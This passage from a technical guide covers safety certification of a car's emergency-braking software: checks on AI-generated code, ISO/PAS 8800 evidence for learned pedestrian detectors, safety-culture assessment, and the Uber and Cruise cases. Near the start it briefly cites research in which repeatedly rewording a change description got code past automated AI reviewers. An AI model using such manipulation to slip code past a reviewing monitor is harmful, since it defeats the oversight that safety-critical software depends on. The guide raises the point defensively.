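Zinovyeva and colleagues recommend keeping the checker independent of the generator. If both use models from the same family, they may miss the same defect. For the example stack, the MISRA checker should be a conventional tool, and someone who has not seen the generated code should write the tests from the requirement. An agent that writes braking code should also not have permission to change the checker's settings, the expected test results or the deviation register.

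An AI reviewer can help as an additional check, but the description of a code change can influence its verdict. Zinovyeva and colleagues cite security research in which this influence was systematic, and an attacker who kept rewording the description got the change past automated reviewers in every case tested. It therefore makes sense to give an AI reviewer the code and the requirement, but not the code generator's explanation.

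They also recommend logging the prompts, the context, the model's identity and the analyser's reports. For one function, the record could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | `closing_speed`, revision 12 |
| Requirement | SSR-027 (ASIL C) |
| Generator | Model name, exact version and settings |
| Input | Stored prompt, with every file that the assistant read |
| Changes by hand | Both speeds converted to signed 32-bit integers before subtraction |
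| Checks | MISRA checker, with version and settings; eight unit tests by an engineer who had not seen the code |
| Responsible engineer | Name, date and signature |

The log is useful when somebody finds a fault. If one version of a model tends to subtract unsigned speeds, the team can search for every function that came from it. This matters because engineers and assistants both copy existing code, and Zinovyeva and colleagues warn that copying can spread code that breaks the rules. The log will not let the team reproduce a function exactly, since the model may answer differently next time or no longer be available.

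A person has to sign off on the code, because an AI assistant cannot answer an assessor's questions a year later or bear responsibility for an accident. The signature is weak evidence if the engineer signed 40 functions in an afternoon. To check that the engineer understands the code, an assessor can pick one function and ask the engineer to explain it without the assistant's help, including, for example, what it does when the vehicle ahead is faster.

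## Certifying the parts that are learned from data

An engineer can explain what the closing-speed function does when the vehicle ahead is faster, but nobody can explain in the same way why the object detector detects one pedestrian and misses another. The detector's program mostly multiplies the values in an image by numbers called weights, adds up the results and repeats this through many layers. Training sets the weights, often millions of them, and they determine what the detector recognises.

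Suppose the team has two files of weights for the same program. With one file, the detector finds nearly every pedestrian, and with the other, it finds nobody in dark clothing. The MISRA report and the code review are the same for both because the code is the same, and structural coverage doesn't distinguish them either. This evidence helps to rule out faults in the code, but an assessor can't use it to tell which file is dangerous.

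### Why ISO 26262 does not fit a trained network

Rick Salay and two colleagues at the University of Waterloo described this problem in their 2017 paper *An Analysis of ISO 26262*. They assessed whether engineers could use each of the 34 techniques that the standard's first edition lists for individual software units on a component trained by machine learning. About 40 per cent did not apply at all. For example, the rule against using one variable name for several purposes has no meaning for a neural network.

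Other techniques still apply to neural networks. Engineers can test a network at boundary values, because such tests don't depend on how the component works inside. They can also inject faults by breaking connections or changing weights at random. A code walk-through would need adapting, since nobody can follow a network's reasoning by reading its weights. The percentage counts every technique equally, so it does not measure how much safety evidence a team loses.

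A more basic difficulty is that ISO 26262 assumes engineers have a complete specification to check each stage of the work against. A learned component has a set of examples instead, and no such set is complete. Salay and colleagues doubt that anyone could write a full specification for recognising a pedestrian. They suggest partial ones, such as a rule that pedestrians are less than nine feet (2.7 metres) tall. This rule would stop the example car from braking for a lamp post that the detector mistook for a person, but it would not catch the same mistake with a litter bin, and it would not help when the detector missed a person.

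### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires instead

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), moves much of the work from the code to the data and the tests. It sets no maximum miss rate or minimum dataset size, and explains that AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for detailed requirements. It concentrates on helping each project build its own assurance argument, which is a safety case for the AI elements. A process certificate under ISO/PAS 8800, like the one Dongfeng received, therefore cannot mean that a detector reached a prescribed score.

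The requirements are in nine clauses. For the example detector, they could lead to these records:

| Clause | Subject | Possible record for the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Safety management | A plan that names each activity and who is responsible |
| 8 | Assurance argument | The reasons why the test results and other evidence are sufficient |
| 9 | Safety requirements | The miss rate allowed in each condition |
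| 10 | Technology and architecture | The reasons for choosing this network and adding a radar check |
| 11 | Data | Requirements, sources, labels, checks and version of each dataset |
| 12 | Verification and validation | Test results by condition, in simulation and on the road |
| 13 | Safety analysis | Possible causes of missed pedestrians and the measures against them |
| 14 | Operation | A plan for monitoring cars in use and responding to problems |
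| 15 | Frameworks and tools | Evidence that the training and labelling software is reliable |

ISO 26262 still applies to the conventional software around the network. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of a learned battery-charge estimator, first establishes where the standard applies as written and where the team has to adapt it. In the AEB stack, ISO 26262 would cover the code that loads the weights file and checks that the file is intact, and ISO/PAS 8800 would cover the trained network.

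### Setting a requirement for the detector

According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), the team derives the detector's safety requirements from the functional requirements, the safety requirements allocated to the AI system, the range of inputs it must handle, its desired safety properties, the safety analysis and any weaknesses found in operation.

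None of these directly gives the team a number. Werling and colleagues object that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole car into error rates for the AI component, which they say is not the case for cars that let drivers take their eyes off the road. An AEB team also has to do this work, and a badly chosen measure can undermine the work that follows.

Suppose the team requires the detector to find pedestrians in 99 per cent of images. One detector might lose every pedestrian for one image in a hundred, which at worst delays braking slightly. Another might see 99 people in every image and never see the hundredth person at all. Both meet the requirement, but the second will eventually hit someone. A better requirement counts encounters:

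*AISR-08: At night, the detector shall report a pedestrian in dark clothing, 10 to 40 metres ahead and at least half visible, within five images in at least 99 per cent of encounters.*

The figures are illustrative, but an engineer can test this requirement and a reviewer can challenge it, for instance by asking what happens when a parked car hides more than half of the person.

### A sample data requirement

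*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, by Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm (2025), explains how to turn such a requirement into requirements on data. ISO/PAS 8800 treats a dataset much like software, with a life cycle from requirements and design to verification and maintenance. It lists nine properties that a dataset may need: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality (whether the data is still current), traceability and verifiability.

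Their own examples show how easily a data requirement can miss its purpose. One requires at least 10,000 images, all labelled, so 10,000 labelled images of empty road would pass. Another allows up to 70 per cent of a pedestrian to be hidden, so a dataset with every pedestrian in full view would pass, although it would contain none of the difficult cases.

A requirement for the example stack could look like this:

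| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requirement | DR-017: The night test set shall contain at least 475 separate encounters with pedestrians in dark clothing, 10 to 40 metres ahead |
| Supports | AISR-08 |
| Variety | At least 100 people and 50 streets; wet and dry roads; people standing, walking and running; at least 100 encounters with a person between half and three-quarters visible |
| Separation | No person, street or recording session also appears in the training data |
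| Labels | Two people label each encounter separately and a third settles disagreements; at least 100 encounters are staged |
| Version | NIGHT-TEST 3.1, with a checksum; any change creates a new version |
| Reason for the number | 475 encounters with no more than one miss support a miss rate below 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence |

The word "separate" matters because 475 images of one person crossing the road would be 16 seconds of video at 30 images a second. The calculation also holds only if the encounters resemble those that customers will have, so the requirement specifies variety.

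The separation rule prevents data leakage, in which information from the test set gets into training and inflates the score. If engineers put alternate images from one video into the two sets, the detector is tested on scenes nearly identical to those it was trained on. Abbaspour and colleagues cite research on two driving datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, that include the same places in training and testing. When the researchers separated the data by location, the performance of map-building networks dropped significantly. Abbaspour and colleagues found no evidence of controls against leakage in their sources for nuScenes or the Waymo Open Dataset, so a team that uses public data has to check for leakage.

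The staged encounters guard against labelling errors, which can hide the failures that the team is looking for. If the people labelling the images overlook a pedestrian in dark clothing, the test doesn't count it as a failure when the detector overlooks the pedestrian too. The risk is greater when another neural network produces the first set of labels, as is now common, because it may overlook the same people as the detector. In a staged encounter, the team knows where the pedestrian is without looking at the image.

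### Training records and repeated attempts

A useful training record identifies the data, program, libraries and settings that produced a network, and includes a checksum of the final weights file. An assessor can use the checksum to confirm that a car contains the weights the team tested. The record may not be enough to reproduce the network, because training can give a different result even with the same data, as Salay and colleagues point out.

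The record should also include unsuccessful attempts. Suppose a team trains 20 detectors, each of which misses 1.5 per cent of pedestrians. In this example, a detector must get through 300 encounters without a miss to show that it misses fewer than 1 per cent. Each detector has a 1.1 per cent chance of passing (0.985³⁰⁰), but if their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 19 per cent. An assessor who sees only the successful test would believe that the detector meets the limit.

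The usual protection is to train on one dataset, compare versions on a second and keep a third for the final test. A log of every run on the final test set shows whether the team kept to this. If the log contains 20 runs, the team needs a fresh test set.

### Evaluation by condition

An average can also hide a dangerous weakness. Suppose the detector misses 100 pedestrians in 10,000 encounters, which gives a respectable miss rate of 1 per cent:

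| Condition | Encounters | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 9,500 | 38 | 0.4% |
| Night, dark clothing | 500 | 62 | 12.4% |
| All | 10,000 | 100 | 1.0% |

The team therefore has to report results for each combination of conditions, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Four kinds of lighting, four of weather, three of clothing and three degrees of visibility make 144. At 300 encounters each, the team would need 43,200 encounters even if the detector never missed.

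Simulated images can fill some of the gaps. Abbaspour and colleagues suggest using them for hazardous shadows, and regard the results as objective evidence that the system meets its requirements in extreme conditions. That claim is too strong unless the team has shown that the detector responds to simulated shadows as it does to real ones. The team could check this by recreating a few hundred real encounters in the simulator and seeing whether the detector misses the same people.

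The assurance argument has to connect these results to a claim about the car. They can support the claim that the detector misses fewer than 1 per cent of pedestrians in each listed condition. The claim that the list contains every important condition depends on accident data, road recordings and judgement, and is usually much harder to defend.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a complete public safety case for a pedestrian emergency-braking system with a learned component. It follows AMLAS, a method for building such cases for machine learning, and includes all 34 documents and other items that the method prescribes. The system brakes for pedestrians on rural roads, but only in a simulator, and its developers insist that it never be used in a real vehicle. A team building an emergency-braking system can learn from it how to organise the safety argument, but would need its own evidence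 for every claim about real roads.

### Monitoring the detector in use

No test set will contain everything that customers' cars encounter on the road, so ISO/PAS 8800 also calls for measures after the car goes on sale. The software can monitor for signs that its surroundings have changed, such as images that differ from the training data or a drop in the detector's confidence scores.

A neural network's confidence score is an unreliable warning of error. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) explains that networks can be wrong with high confidence, particularly when conditions differ from those in training. A more careful method runs the network many times with small random changes and measures how much the answers vary. In one experiment the paper cites, with a network that steers a car, each estimate took 128 runs.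 If each run took 10 milliseconds and they ran one after another, an estimate would take 1.28 seconds, nearly twice the 670 milliseconds that the example car has to spare for the pedestrian 20 metres ahead.

A missed pedestrian is also hard to find afterwards, because the detector's log has no entry for a person it did not detect. The AEB team could save the images whenever the radar reports an object that the camera's detector does not, or the driver brakes hard and the software does not react. Engineers could then label these cases and add them to the training data. Retraining on them produces a new detector, which the team must assess as a change.

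### Code quality in 178 research projects

Researchers publish the code behind many new detectors, and carmakers' engineers may want to build on it. *From Leaderboard to Deployment* (Camara, Adams and Givigi, March 2026) examines the quality of this code.

The researchers started with 719 entries on the public rankings for two sets of driving data, KITTI and nuScenes. Nearly 60 per cent of the entries had no link to code. Removing duplicates, dead links, variants of the same model and projects that contained only documentation left 178 code repositories. The researchers ran three tools for checking Python code on each one. Pylint looks for programming errors, Bandit looks for security weaknesses, and Radon measures the code's size and estimates how easy it is to maintain.

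Only 13 repositories, or 7.3 per cent, had no critical errors and no high-severity security issues. The researchers call these "production-ready", but they did not test whether the detectors find pedestrians, run in time or meet any requirement of ISO 26262.

The test may also have been too strict in some respects. About 90 per cent of repositories had at least one critical error, a category that includes failures to import a library. Pylint can report such a failure just because the library isn't installed on the computer running the check. Bandit raised false alarms too, flagging the word "predicted" as a possible password in seven repositories.

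One of the most worrying patterns, found in 69 repositories, is code that ignores certain errors and carries on. Camara and colleagues give the example of a program that tries to load its weights and does nothing if this fails. A detector with this fault might run with untrained weights and recognise nothing, while the rest of the car's software continued to rely on it. Bandit rates the pattern as low severity, so a repository could contain it and still pass, and it did not affect the 7.3 per cent figure.

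The study also looked at continuous integration and continuous delivery (CI/CD) pipelines, which automatically build and test the software after each change. Only 7.3 per cent of the repositories used one. These repositories scored higher for maintainability, but they also had 34 contributors on average, compared with 2.3 for the others. Among teams of similar size, projects with pipelines still scored higher, at 69 to 74 points against 65 to 70, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. The pipelines may help, or better-organised teams may be more likely to set them up.

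These results are a poor guide to the code in cars, because a carmaker can take a network design from a research project, train it on its own data and run the weights in software written separately for the vehicle. The study is still a good reason to inspect published code before reusing any of it, including the parts that never run in the car. If a training program silently skips damaged night-time images, for example, the detector will learn less about night scenes, and checking the vehicle's own code won't reveal the cause.

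### Checking ISO/PAS 8800 in an automated pipeline

A pipeline that tests code after every change could also check the evidence for a learned component. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026) investigated this in *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, written in partnership with IBM. They interviewed 12 safety engineers, researchers and other specialists, most in Sweden, about how companies apply ISO/PAS 8800. They then drew up proposals and discussed them with six more practitioners.

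Several interviewees knew ISO/PAS 8800, but their companies generally had no formal process for following it. They described difficulties throughout development. Some said teams write requirements or hazard analyses after the code, and one said evidence for a safety case is scattered and people collect it by hand. Interviewees also found it hard to combine frequent software updates with standards that expect a fixed sequence of documents.

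The thesis rates how far AI tools could help with five of the nine clauses:

| Work | Help from AI | Possible automation |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | High | Medium |
| Assurance argument | High | Medium |
| Safety requirements | Medium | Low |
| Data | High | High |
| Verification and validation | Medium | High for verification, medium for validation |

The interviewees wanted a person involved in all five areas, mainly because an AI tool cannot be held accountable. According to the thesis, data was the only area where that person could feasibly supervise some of the work without taking part in each step.

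These ratings are informed opinions, not measurements. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld did not build a pipeline, observe one or audit any company's records. Few of their interviewees had worked with ISO/PAS 8800 in practice, so the interviewees often relied on experience with ISO 26262, which was written for conventional software.

The distinction between verification and validation is still useful for the example stack. Whenever someone changes the dataset, a pipeline could easily verify most of DR-017 by counting the encounters, comparing the streets with those in the training data and confirming that two people labelled each encounter. It could stop the release if any check failed. But it could not establish that dark clothing at night is the right condition to worry about, or that 99 per cent is good enough.

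### One network or a learned driver with a supervisor

So far, the learned part of the example stack has only detected objects, and conventional code has decided when to brake. Some newer driving systems use an end-to-end network, which turns sensor data into a planned path or a command to steer or brake. The alternative is to put a learned driver behind a simpler, conventional supervisor, as a team can do with outside software. The choice changes what the team has to certify:

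| | End-to-end network alone | Learned driver with a supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Part that must meet the safety goals | The entire network | The supervisor, its sensors and its fallback, for the hazards it covers |
| Main evidence | Driving behaviour in a very wide range of conditions | Conventional software evidence for the supervisor, and driving tests for every other hazard |
| Independence | None to claim | The team must show that a fault in the network cannot disable or mislead the supervisor |
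| Main weakness | Failures are hard to locate and rule out | The supervisor can miss dangers or intervene without need |

Salay and colleagues recommended in 2017 that ISO 26262 should not encourage end-to-end learning. The standard assumes that engineers can divide software into stable units and check each one. An end-to-end network may develop parts with recognisable functions during training, but these can change arbitrarily when the team retrains it on slightly different data. In the example stack, the 100-millisecond braking requirement would no longer correspond to any piece of code, so the team could test only whether the car brakes.

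Some end-to-end systems reduce this problem by also reporting the objects and lanes they detect. Testers can compare these reports with labels, which makes a failure easier to investigate. But unless the team tests the connection, a correct report of a pedestrian does not prove that the network will plan a path around them. Engineers can also highlight the parts of an image that influenced a decision. In an example from Mohseni and colleagues, this showed that a steering network responded to lanes, road edges and parked vehicles. They add that designers mostly use such methods to improve a network, and that nobody has shown the methods to be complete enough for a safety assessment.

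A supervisor makes certification more manageable because engineers can specify what it must do. It might calculate the stopping distance to each radar target and brake if the learned driver has not braked in time. This is a form of the "safety envelope" that Salay and colleagues suggest, in which the learned component may choose only among actions known to be safe.

The supervisor has two important limitations. It cannot react to anything its own sensors miss, so if it relies on the same camera as the learned driver, dirt on the lens can stop both from seeing a hazard. It also cannot easily make up for the learned driver's lack of foresight. Suppose a child standing between parked cars steps out 8 metres ahead. At 50 km/h the car needs 10.7 metres to stop, so even a supervisor that reacted instantly would be too late. A good driver would have slowed to 30 km/h on seeing the child between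 the cars, and could then stop in 3.9 metres, with half a second to react. A supervisor that checks only for objects in the car's path would not slow the car before the child steps out, so the team still needs evidence that the learned driver will.

Public descriptions of current products focus on training. Abbaspour and colleagues report that Tesla had gathered more than 9 billion miles of supervised driving data by early 2026. Waymo uses a model called a critic to find poor driving in its records and send those cases to a simulator. Rivian trains end-to-end systems on data from customers' cars, and NVIDIA offers Alpamayo, a set of open models that other developers can use to train their own. These accounts show that companies now use learning for driving decisions as well as for detecting objects. They do not establish which cars on sale rely on one network alone, because a company can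 train an end-to-end network and still run a conventional supervisor beside it.

An assessor can check whether a particular car has an effective supervisor for a hazard by finding which program sends the final brake request and feeding a dangerous command into the software just before that point. If the command reaches the brakes, the supervisor for that hazard is missing or ineffective.

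## Engineering culture and independent assessment

An assessor who feeds a dangerous command into the software tests one protection on one day. If a test driver noticed a weakness in that protection a year earlier, it depends on the organisation whether anyone recorded it and whether a manager delayed the launch to fix it. Part 2 of ISO 26262 sets requirements for the organisation and calls for people outside the team to check the team's work.

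### What ISO 26262 requires of an organisation

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) sets company-wide rules, separate from those for each project, on safety culture, competence, quality management and the handling of safety anomalies. *Safety Culture*, a book chapter on automotive safety, explains the standard's idea of culture as the lasting values, attitudes, motivations and knowledge that lead an organisation to put safety ahead of competing goals. Cost, schedule and political urgency must not outweigh protecting the public from unreasonable risk.

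The standard goes beyond good intentions by adding duties that leave records. The company has to write its own safety rules, give the people responsible for safety enough resources and authority, and make sure they have the skills and experience their jobs need. Each project needs a safety manager to plan the safety work and track its progress. In the example project, an assessor could ask who judged that most drivers on a motorway keep enough distance, and how many hazards that person had rated before.

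A safety anomaly is a condition that departs from what engineers expected and could lead to harm, such as a test car braking for the shadow of a bridge. ISO lists rules for managing anomalies among the main changes in the 2018 edition of ISO 26262. The people responsible may close a report only when they have put an adequate safety measure in place or explained why the remaining risk is not unreasonable. If they can do neither, they have to escalate it. Engineers can't close the report about the bridge just because they failed to reproduce the braking, since the car may still brake there.

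An annex to Part 2 lists signs of poor and good safety culture. These are some of them in paraphrase, with evidence that an assessor might look for in the AEB project:

| Poor sign | Good sign | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can trace who was accountable for a decision | Records show who decided | A name and a reason beside the 0.9-second braking threshold |
| Cost and schedule always come first | Safety has the highest priority | A launch date that moved after reports of false braking |
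| Rewards favour cost and schedule | Rewards support safety, and dangerous shortcuts have consequences | The rules for the project manager's bonus |
| The people who do the work influence those who judge it | Reviewers have enough independence | An organisation chart |
| The team relies on testing at the end | The team finds problems early | The dates of anomaly reports |
| Colleagues shun anyone who disagrees | Managers look for different views | Minutes that record an objection and the answer to it |

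The annex is guidance, so a company does not fail an assessment just for showing one of the listed signs of poor culture. The list is still useful because most of its entries describe behaviour that leaves evidence.

### Reviews, audits and assessments

ISO 26262 defines three kinds of independent checks, which it calls confirmation measures. A confirmation review examines one important work product, such as the hazard analysis. According to the trade site 42how, the reviewer checks that the work product is correct, complete, consistent and adequate by the standard's requirements. A functional safety audit examines the process. According to ZVEI, it aims to confirm that the company carries out the safety plan and the processes the standard specifies, and verbal statements are not enough. A functional safety assessment draws on the reviews and the audit to judge whether the product achieves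 functional safety.

The standard grades the independence of the person who does the checking:

- I0: the standard recommends the check but does not require it, and someone other than the author should do it.
- I1: someone other than the author must do it.
- I2: the checker must also come from outside the team and report to a different direct superior.
- I3: the checker must be independent of the department that did the work in management, resources and authority to release the product.

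The highest ASIL among the product's safety goals determines the level:

| Confirmation measure | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the hazard analysis | I3 | I3 | I3 |
| Review of the safety case | I1 | I2 | I3 |
| Functional safety audit | I0 | I2 | I3 |
| Functional safety assessment | I0 | I2 | I3 |

The example stack has an ASIL C goal, so its assessor needs I2 independence. An engineer from the same company qualifies if they have a different boss. I2 still allows both bosses to answer to a director whose bonus depends on the launch date. I3 should prevent that, but the assessor can still come from another department of the same company.

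The hazard analysis needs I3 at every rating because a lenient rating can remove the requirement for the assessment, which is the check most likely to expose it. If the team had rated false braking on the motorway as "simply controllable" (C1) instead of C2, the goal would have dropped from ASIL C to ASIL B, and the assessment would have been recommended but not required. Having somebody independent review the rating first guards against this.

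### How an assessment might go

ISO 26262 includes a sample assessment agenda for a product with an ASIL D goal, but assessors have considerable freedom. For release 4.2 of the example stack, the assessors' visit might last a week.

The assessor first reads the hazard analysis, the safety plan, the safety case and the findings of earlier assessments, then selects a few items to trace from start to finish. One could be the full-braking requirement, from its safety goal to its test results. Another could be the operating system's safety manual, to see how the team met each condition of use. A third could be the report about the bridge, from the test driver's first note to the decision to close the report. It is best to announce the selection on the morning of the visit, so that nobody can tidy those files beforehand.

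Random samples are useful for finding common failings but often miss rare ones. If the team has closed 400 anomaly reports, three of them wrongly, and the assessor reads 30 at random, the chance of finding at least one of the three is 21 per cent. It therefore makes sense to read every closed report about the brake command or false braking, and to sample the rest at random.

Interviews can reveal what the files leave out. The assessor might speak separately to the project manager, the safety manager, the author of the braking decision, a tester, and an engineer whose anomaly report the team rejected. An assessment tool from the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, usefully pairs its questions, so that managers explain, with examples, how they show their commitment to safety, and staff explain how management shows it. If the project manager says that any engineer can stop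 a release, but the tester has no idea how to do so, that right has little effect in practice.

Assessors commonly sort their findings into major, minor and observations. In the example project, these could be:

| Finding | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis or test covers a frozen radar that repeats its last distance | Major | The car could brake on a clear road, and no evidence shows that it won't |
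| Two of 30 sampled anomalies have no reason for closure, though later tests cover both | Minor | The rule failed, but other evidence limits the risk |
| Only one engineer understands the watchdog | Observation | Nothing is wrong yet |

The assessor then recommends acceptance, conditional acceptance or rejection. Conditional acceptance means that functional safety is already evident despite some open points, which the assessor lists in the report with the conditions for settling them. The two unexplained closures would fit this description. For the frozen radar, the assessor should recommend rejection until the team has done the missing analysis, because without it nobody can say that the function is safe.

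A good condition specifies the person responsible, a deadline before launch, and the evidence needed to show it has been met. Once the cars are on sale, the company has its revenue and drivers bear the risk, so the company is under much less pressure to finish the work. Assessors should also check what happened to last year's conditions, so that an open hazard is not simply recorded as "tolerable", as happened with the Nimrod aircraft.

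### Five indicators of culture

Some signs of culture can be counted. Five candidates are fairly easy to extract from a project's records, and a team under pressure can manipulate all of them:

| Indicator | Worrying result | How a team could game it | Cross-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of open safety issues | Serious issues stay open for months | Close an issue and reopen it under a new number, or lower its severity | Follow a sample from the first report |
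| Releases delayed for safety | None in many releases | Describe an ordinary delay as a safety decision | Read what people wrote at the time |
| Approval of deviations | The approver also owns the schedule | Let a safety engineer sign what the project manager decided | Ask the signer to explain one, and count refusals |
| Review depth against change size | Large changes pass in minutes | Split changes up, or leave a review window open over lunch | Plant a fault and see whether anyone finds it |
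| Staff turnover on critical modules | Most authors have left | Keep the name of a former expert as "owner" | Compare the version history with the staff list |

The median age of open issues can be misleading even when nobody manipulates it. Suppose a team has 40 open issues, three of which concern false braking and have been open for 400 days. The median could still be 20 days, which looks healthy. The assessor should look at the oldest serious issues rather than the median.

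A team that has delayed no releases may be finding its problems early, or its members may be afraid to mention them. Emails from the week before a launch may show which. If an engineer asked for a delay, the manager refused and both wrote down their reasons, that is better evidence of a working culture than a year without any such request.

A very fast review is strong evidence that the reviewer did not check the code carefully. If a reviewer approved a 1,200-line change to the braking decision after ten minutes, they worked at 7,200 lines an hour, while a careful reviewer manages perhaps 200. A slow review is weaker evidence of care, because the reviewer may have spent some of that time on other things.

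High turnover makes other weaknesses more dangerous. It is not in itself a sign of bad culture, because people leave for many reasons. But if four of the five people who wrote the watchdog have left, the team depends much more on its documents, so the assessor should examine them more closely.

Khabbaz Saberi, Benders and colleagues (2018), in *A method for quantitative measurement of safety culture based on ISO 26262*, proposed a way to measure a development department's culture against the standard. Such a score could help a company compare its departments, but it wouldn't show whether a better score means fewer accidents. Research on that question comes mostly from workplaces where people get hurt on the job.

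In those workplaces, scores on safety questionnaires do correlate with injuries. A 2009 meta-analysis by Michael Christian and colleagues found that, of the factors it compared, a work group's shared view of safety had the strongest association with accidents and injuries. But a 2010 meta-analysis by Jeremy Beus and colleagues found that injuries predicted an organisation's later safety climate better than the climate predicted later injuries. People who have just seen a colleague hurt rate their employer lower, so part of the correlation comes from injuries affecting the answers. The findings may also not carry over to software, because a company can work hard to prevent falls and burns and still miss a wrong subtraction in its braking code.

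These studies would be hard to repeat for car software because serious failures are too rare. Suppose one supplier's poor culture causes an average of two recalls a year, while a better competitor averages one. In any given year, the better company still has a 39 per cent chance of having at least as many recalls. An assessor can use the five indicators to decide where to look, but has no basis for turning them into a predicted accident rate.

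### Uber's test car in Tempe

Investigations after accidents offer another kind of test. They show whether an assessor could have seen the trouble beforehand.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had modified, with one employee in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US accident investigators at the NTSB, identifies the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road. Her phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. The report also lists Uber's weak risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, "all a consequence of its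 inadequate safety culture".

The engineering decisions are more instructive. The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and ignored her earlier positions each time the classification changed. It could not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators for that situation. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, but was designed to delay braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms. After that second it still did not brake hard, because Uber had programmed it not to when braking could no longer prevent a crash.

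Without this choice, the car would have braked as soon as it recognised the emergency and, by a rough calculation, hit the woman at about 25 mph instead of 39. The calculation assumes a speed of 44 mph, 22.5 metres of road, the system's own braking limit of 0.71 g and 0.2 seconds for the brakes to take hold.

Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking because its radar might interfere with Uber's. About five months before the crash, Uber had removed the second employee from each car, which allowed it to put more cars on the road. Each of these decisions had a practical reason but removed a layer of protection, and nobody was responsible for assessing their combined effect. The division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations managed safety alongside other duties, without experience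 in safety management.

Uber's policies might have satisfied an assessor who didn't check how they were enforced. The company banned phones at the wheel, required drug tests and had a camera pointing at the operator. But it could not document how often supervisors checked the videos, and the supervisors said they rarely did. The operator had never taken a drug test for the company. On an earlier pass through the same stretch of road that evening, she had looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds. In the last quarter of 2017, she had received an award for professionalism, collaboration and initiative. An assessor who asked to see the previous month's video checks would probably have discovered the lack of supervision within an hour.

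None of the five indicators would have done so as directly. The clearest warnings were a vacant position and missing records, which suggests that an assessor should look for those before calculating anything. Some caution is warranted because the investigators already knew the outcome. Other developers may have had equally thin supervision without a fatal crash, and the NTSB did not compare them.

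Uber's later changes show that safer choices were available. It moved its radars to another frequency so that the Volvo's braking system could stay on, put a second person back in the car, created a safety department independent of the developers, and let any employee ask for testing to stop. The company expected to take four to five years to fully implement its new safety management system, so assessors have reason for some scepticism when a supplier announces a new safety culture six months before an audit.

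### Cruise and its regulators

Many people at Cruise, the self-driving subsidiary of General Motors, knew about the problem. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which struck her and stopped briefly. Its software mistook the impact for a side collision, so the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

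The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated what Cruise then told the authorities, in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. The events of the next morning were:

| Time on 3 October | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:14 | The full video becomes available, but no one receives a notification |
| 3:45 | A message on the company's chat system mentions the dragging |
| 6:00 and 6:45 | Leaders discuss it in two meetings, with 109 people attending one or both |
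| 6:28 | Staff receive a link to the full video |
| 10:30 | Cruise meets NHTSA |
| 11:30 | Cruise meets California's Department of Motor Vehicles |

Cruise's staff planned to play the video to the officials and let it "speak for itself". In both meetings, connection problems probably kept the officials from seeing it properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The chief legal officer and the head of global government affairs went into briefings without knowing about it. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA, which were mainly a paralegal's responsibility, also left it out. The Department of Motor Vehicles learned of the dragging from another agency and suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars on 24 October.

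More than 100 employees had the information, but no single person was responsible for making sure it reached the regulators. Quinn Emanuel's lawyers wrote that there was "no captain of the ship" and described an "us versus them" attitude to officials. Staff at an AEB supplier could likewise discuss an anomaly at length without anyone escalating it. An assessor can check for this by picking an old anomaly and asking who had to inform the carmaker, by when, and where the message is. The lawyers also recommended making specific people responsible for accident reports, with a regulatory lawyer and either a chief safety officer or a senior engineer approving each one.

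Their report also shows why readers should check who commissioned an outside review and what it covered. They interviewed 88 people and collected more than 205,000 documents, but their clients were Cruise and General Motors, and they interviewed no regulators. They did not examine Cruise's safety processes, and the engineers Cruise hired to study the crash also excluded safety culture. Two thorough reviews therefore left open whether the company developed its cars safely.

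The lawyers strongly criticized Cruise's leaders, many of whom had already left. But they wrote that the evidence did not establish that anyone had set out to mislead officials, although some of it indicated that two senior employees were relieved when the Department of Motor Vehicles did not notice the dragging. Welch (2024), in *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle*, reported that General Motors hoped its admission of poor leadership would help get the cars back on the road. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and accepted a $500,000 fine.

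The software engineer Dan Luu thinks the conduct that the lawyers condemned is normal in technology companies, and probably more open than at most large ones. If he is right, a carmaker that buys software from such a company should not assume that it will report bad news the way a traditional parts maker would.

### Boeing's delegated inspectors

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor that measures the angle of the oncoming air triggered new flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. The aircraft had two such sensors, one on each side, but MCAS relied on only one at a time, as if the system in the braking example could act on the detector's output without checking it against the radar.

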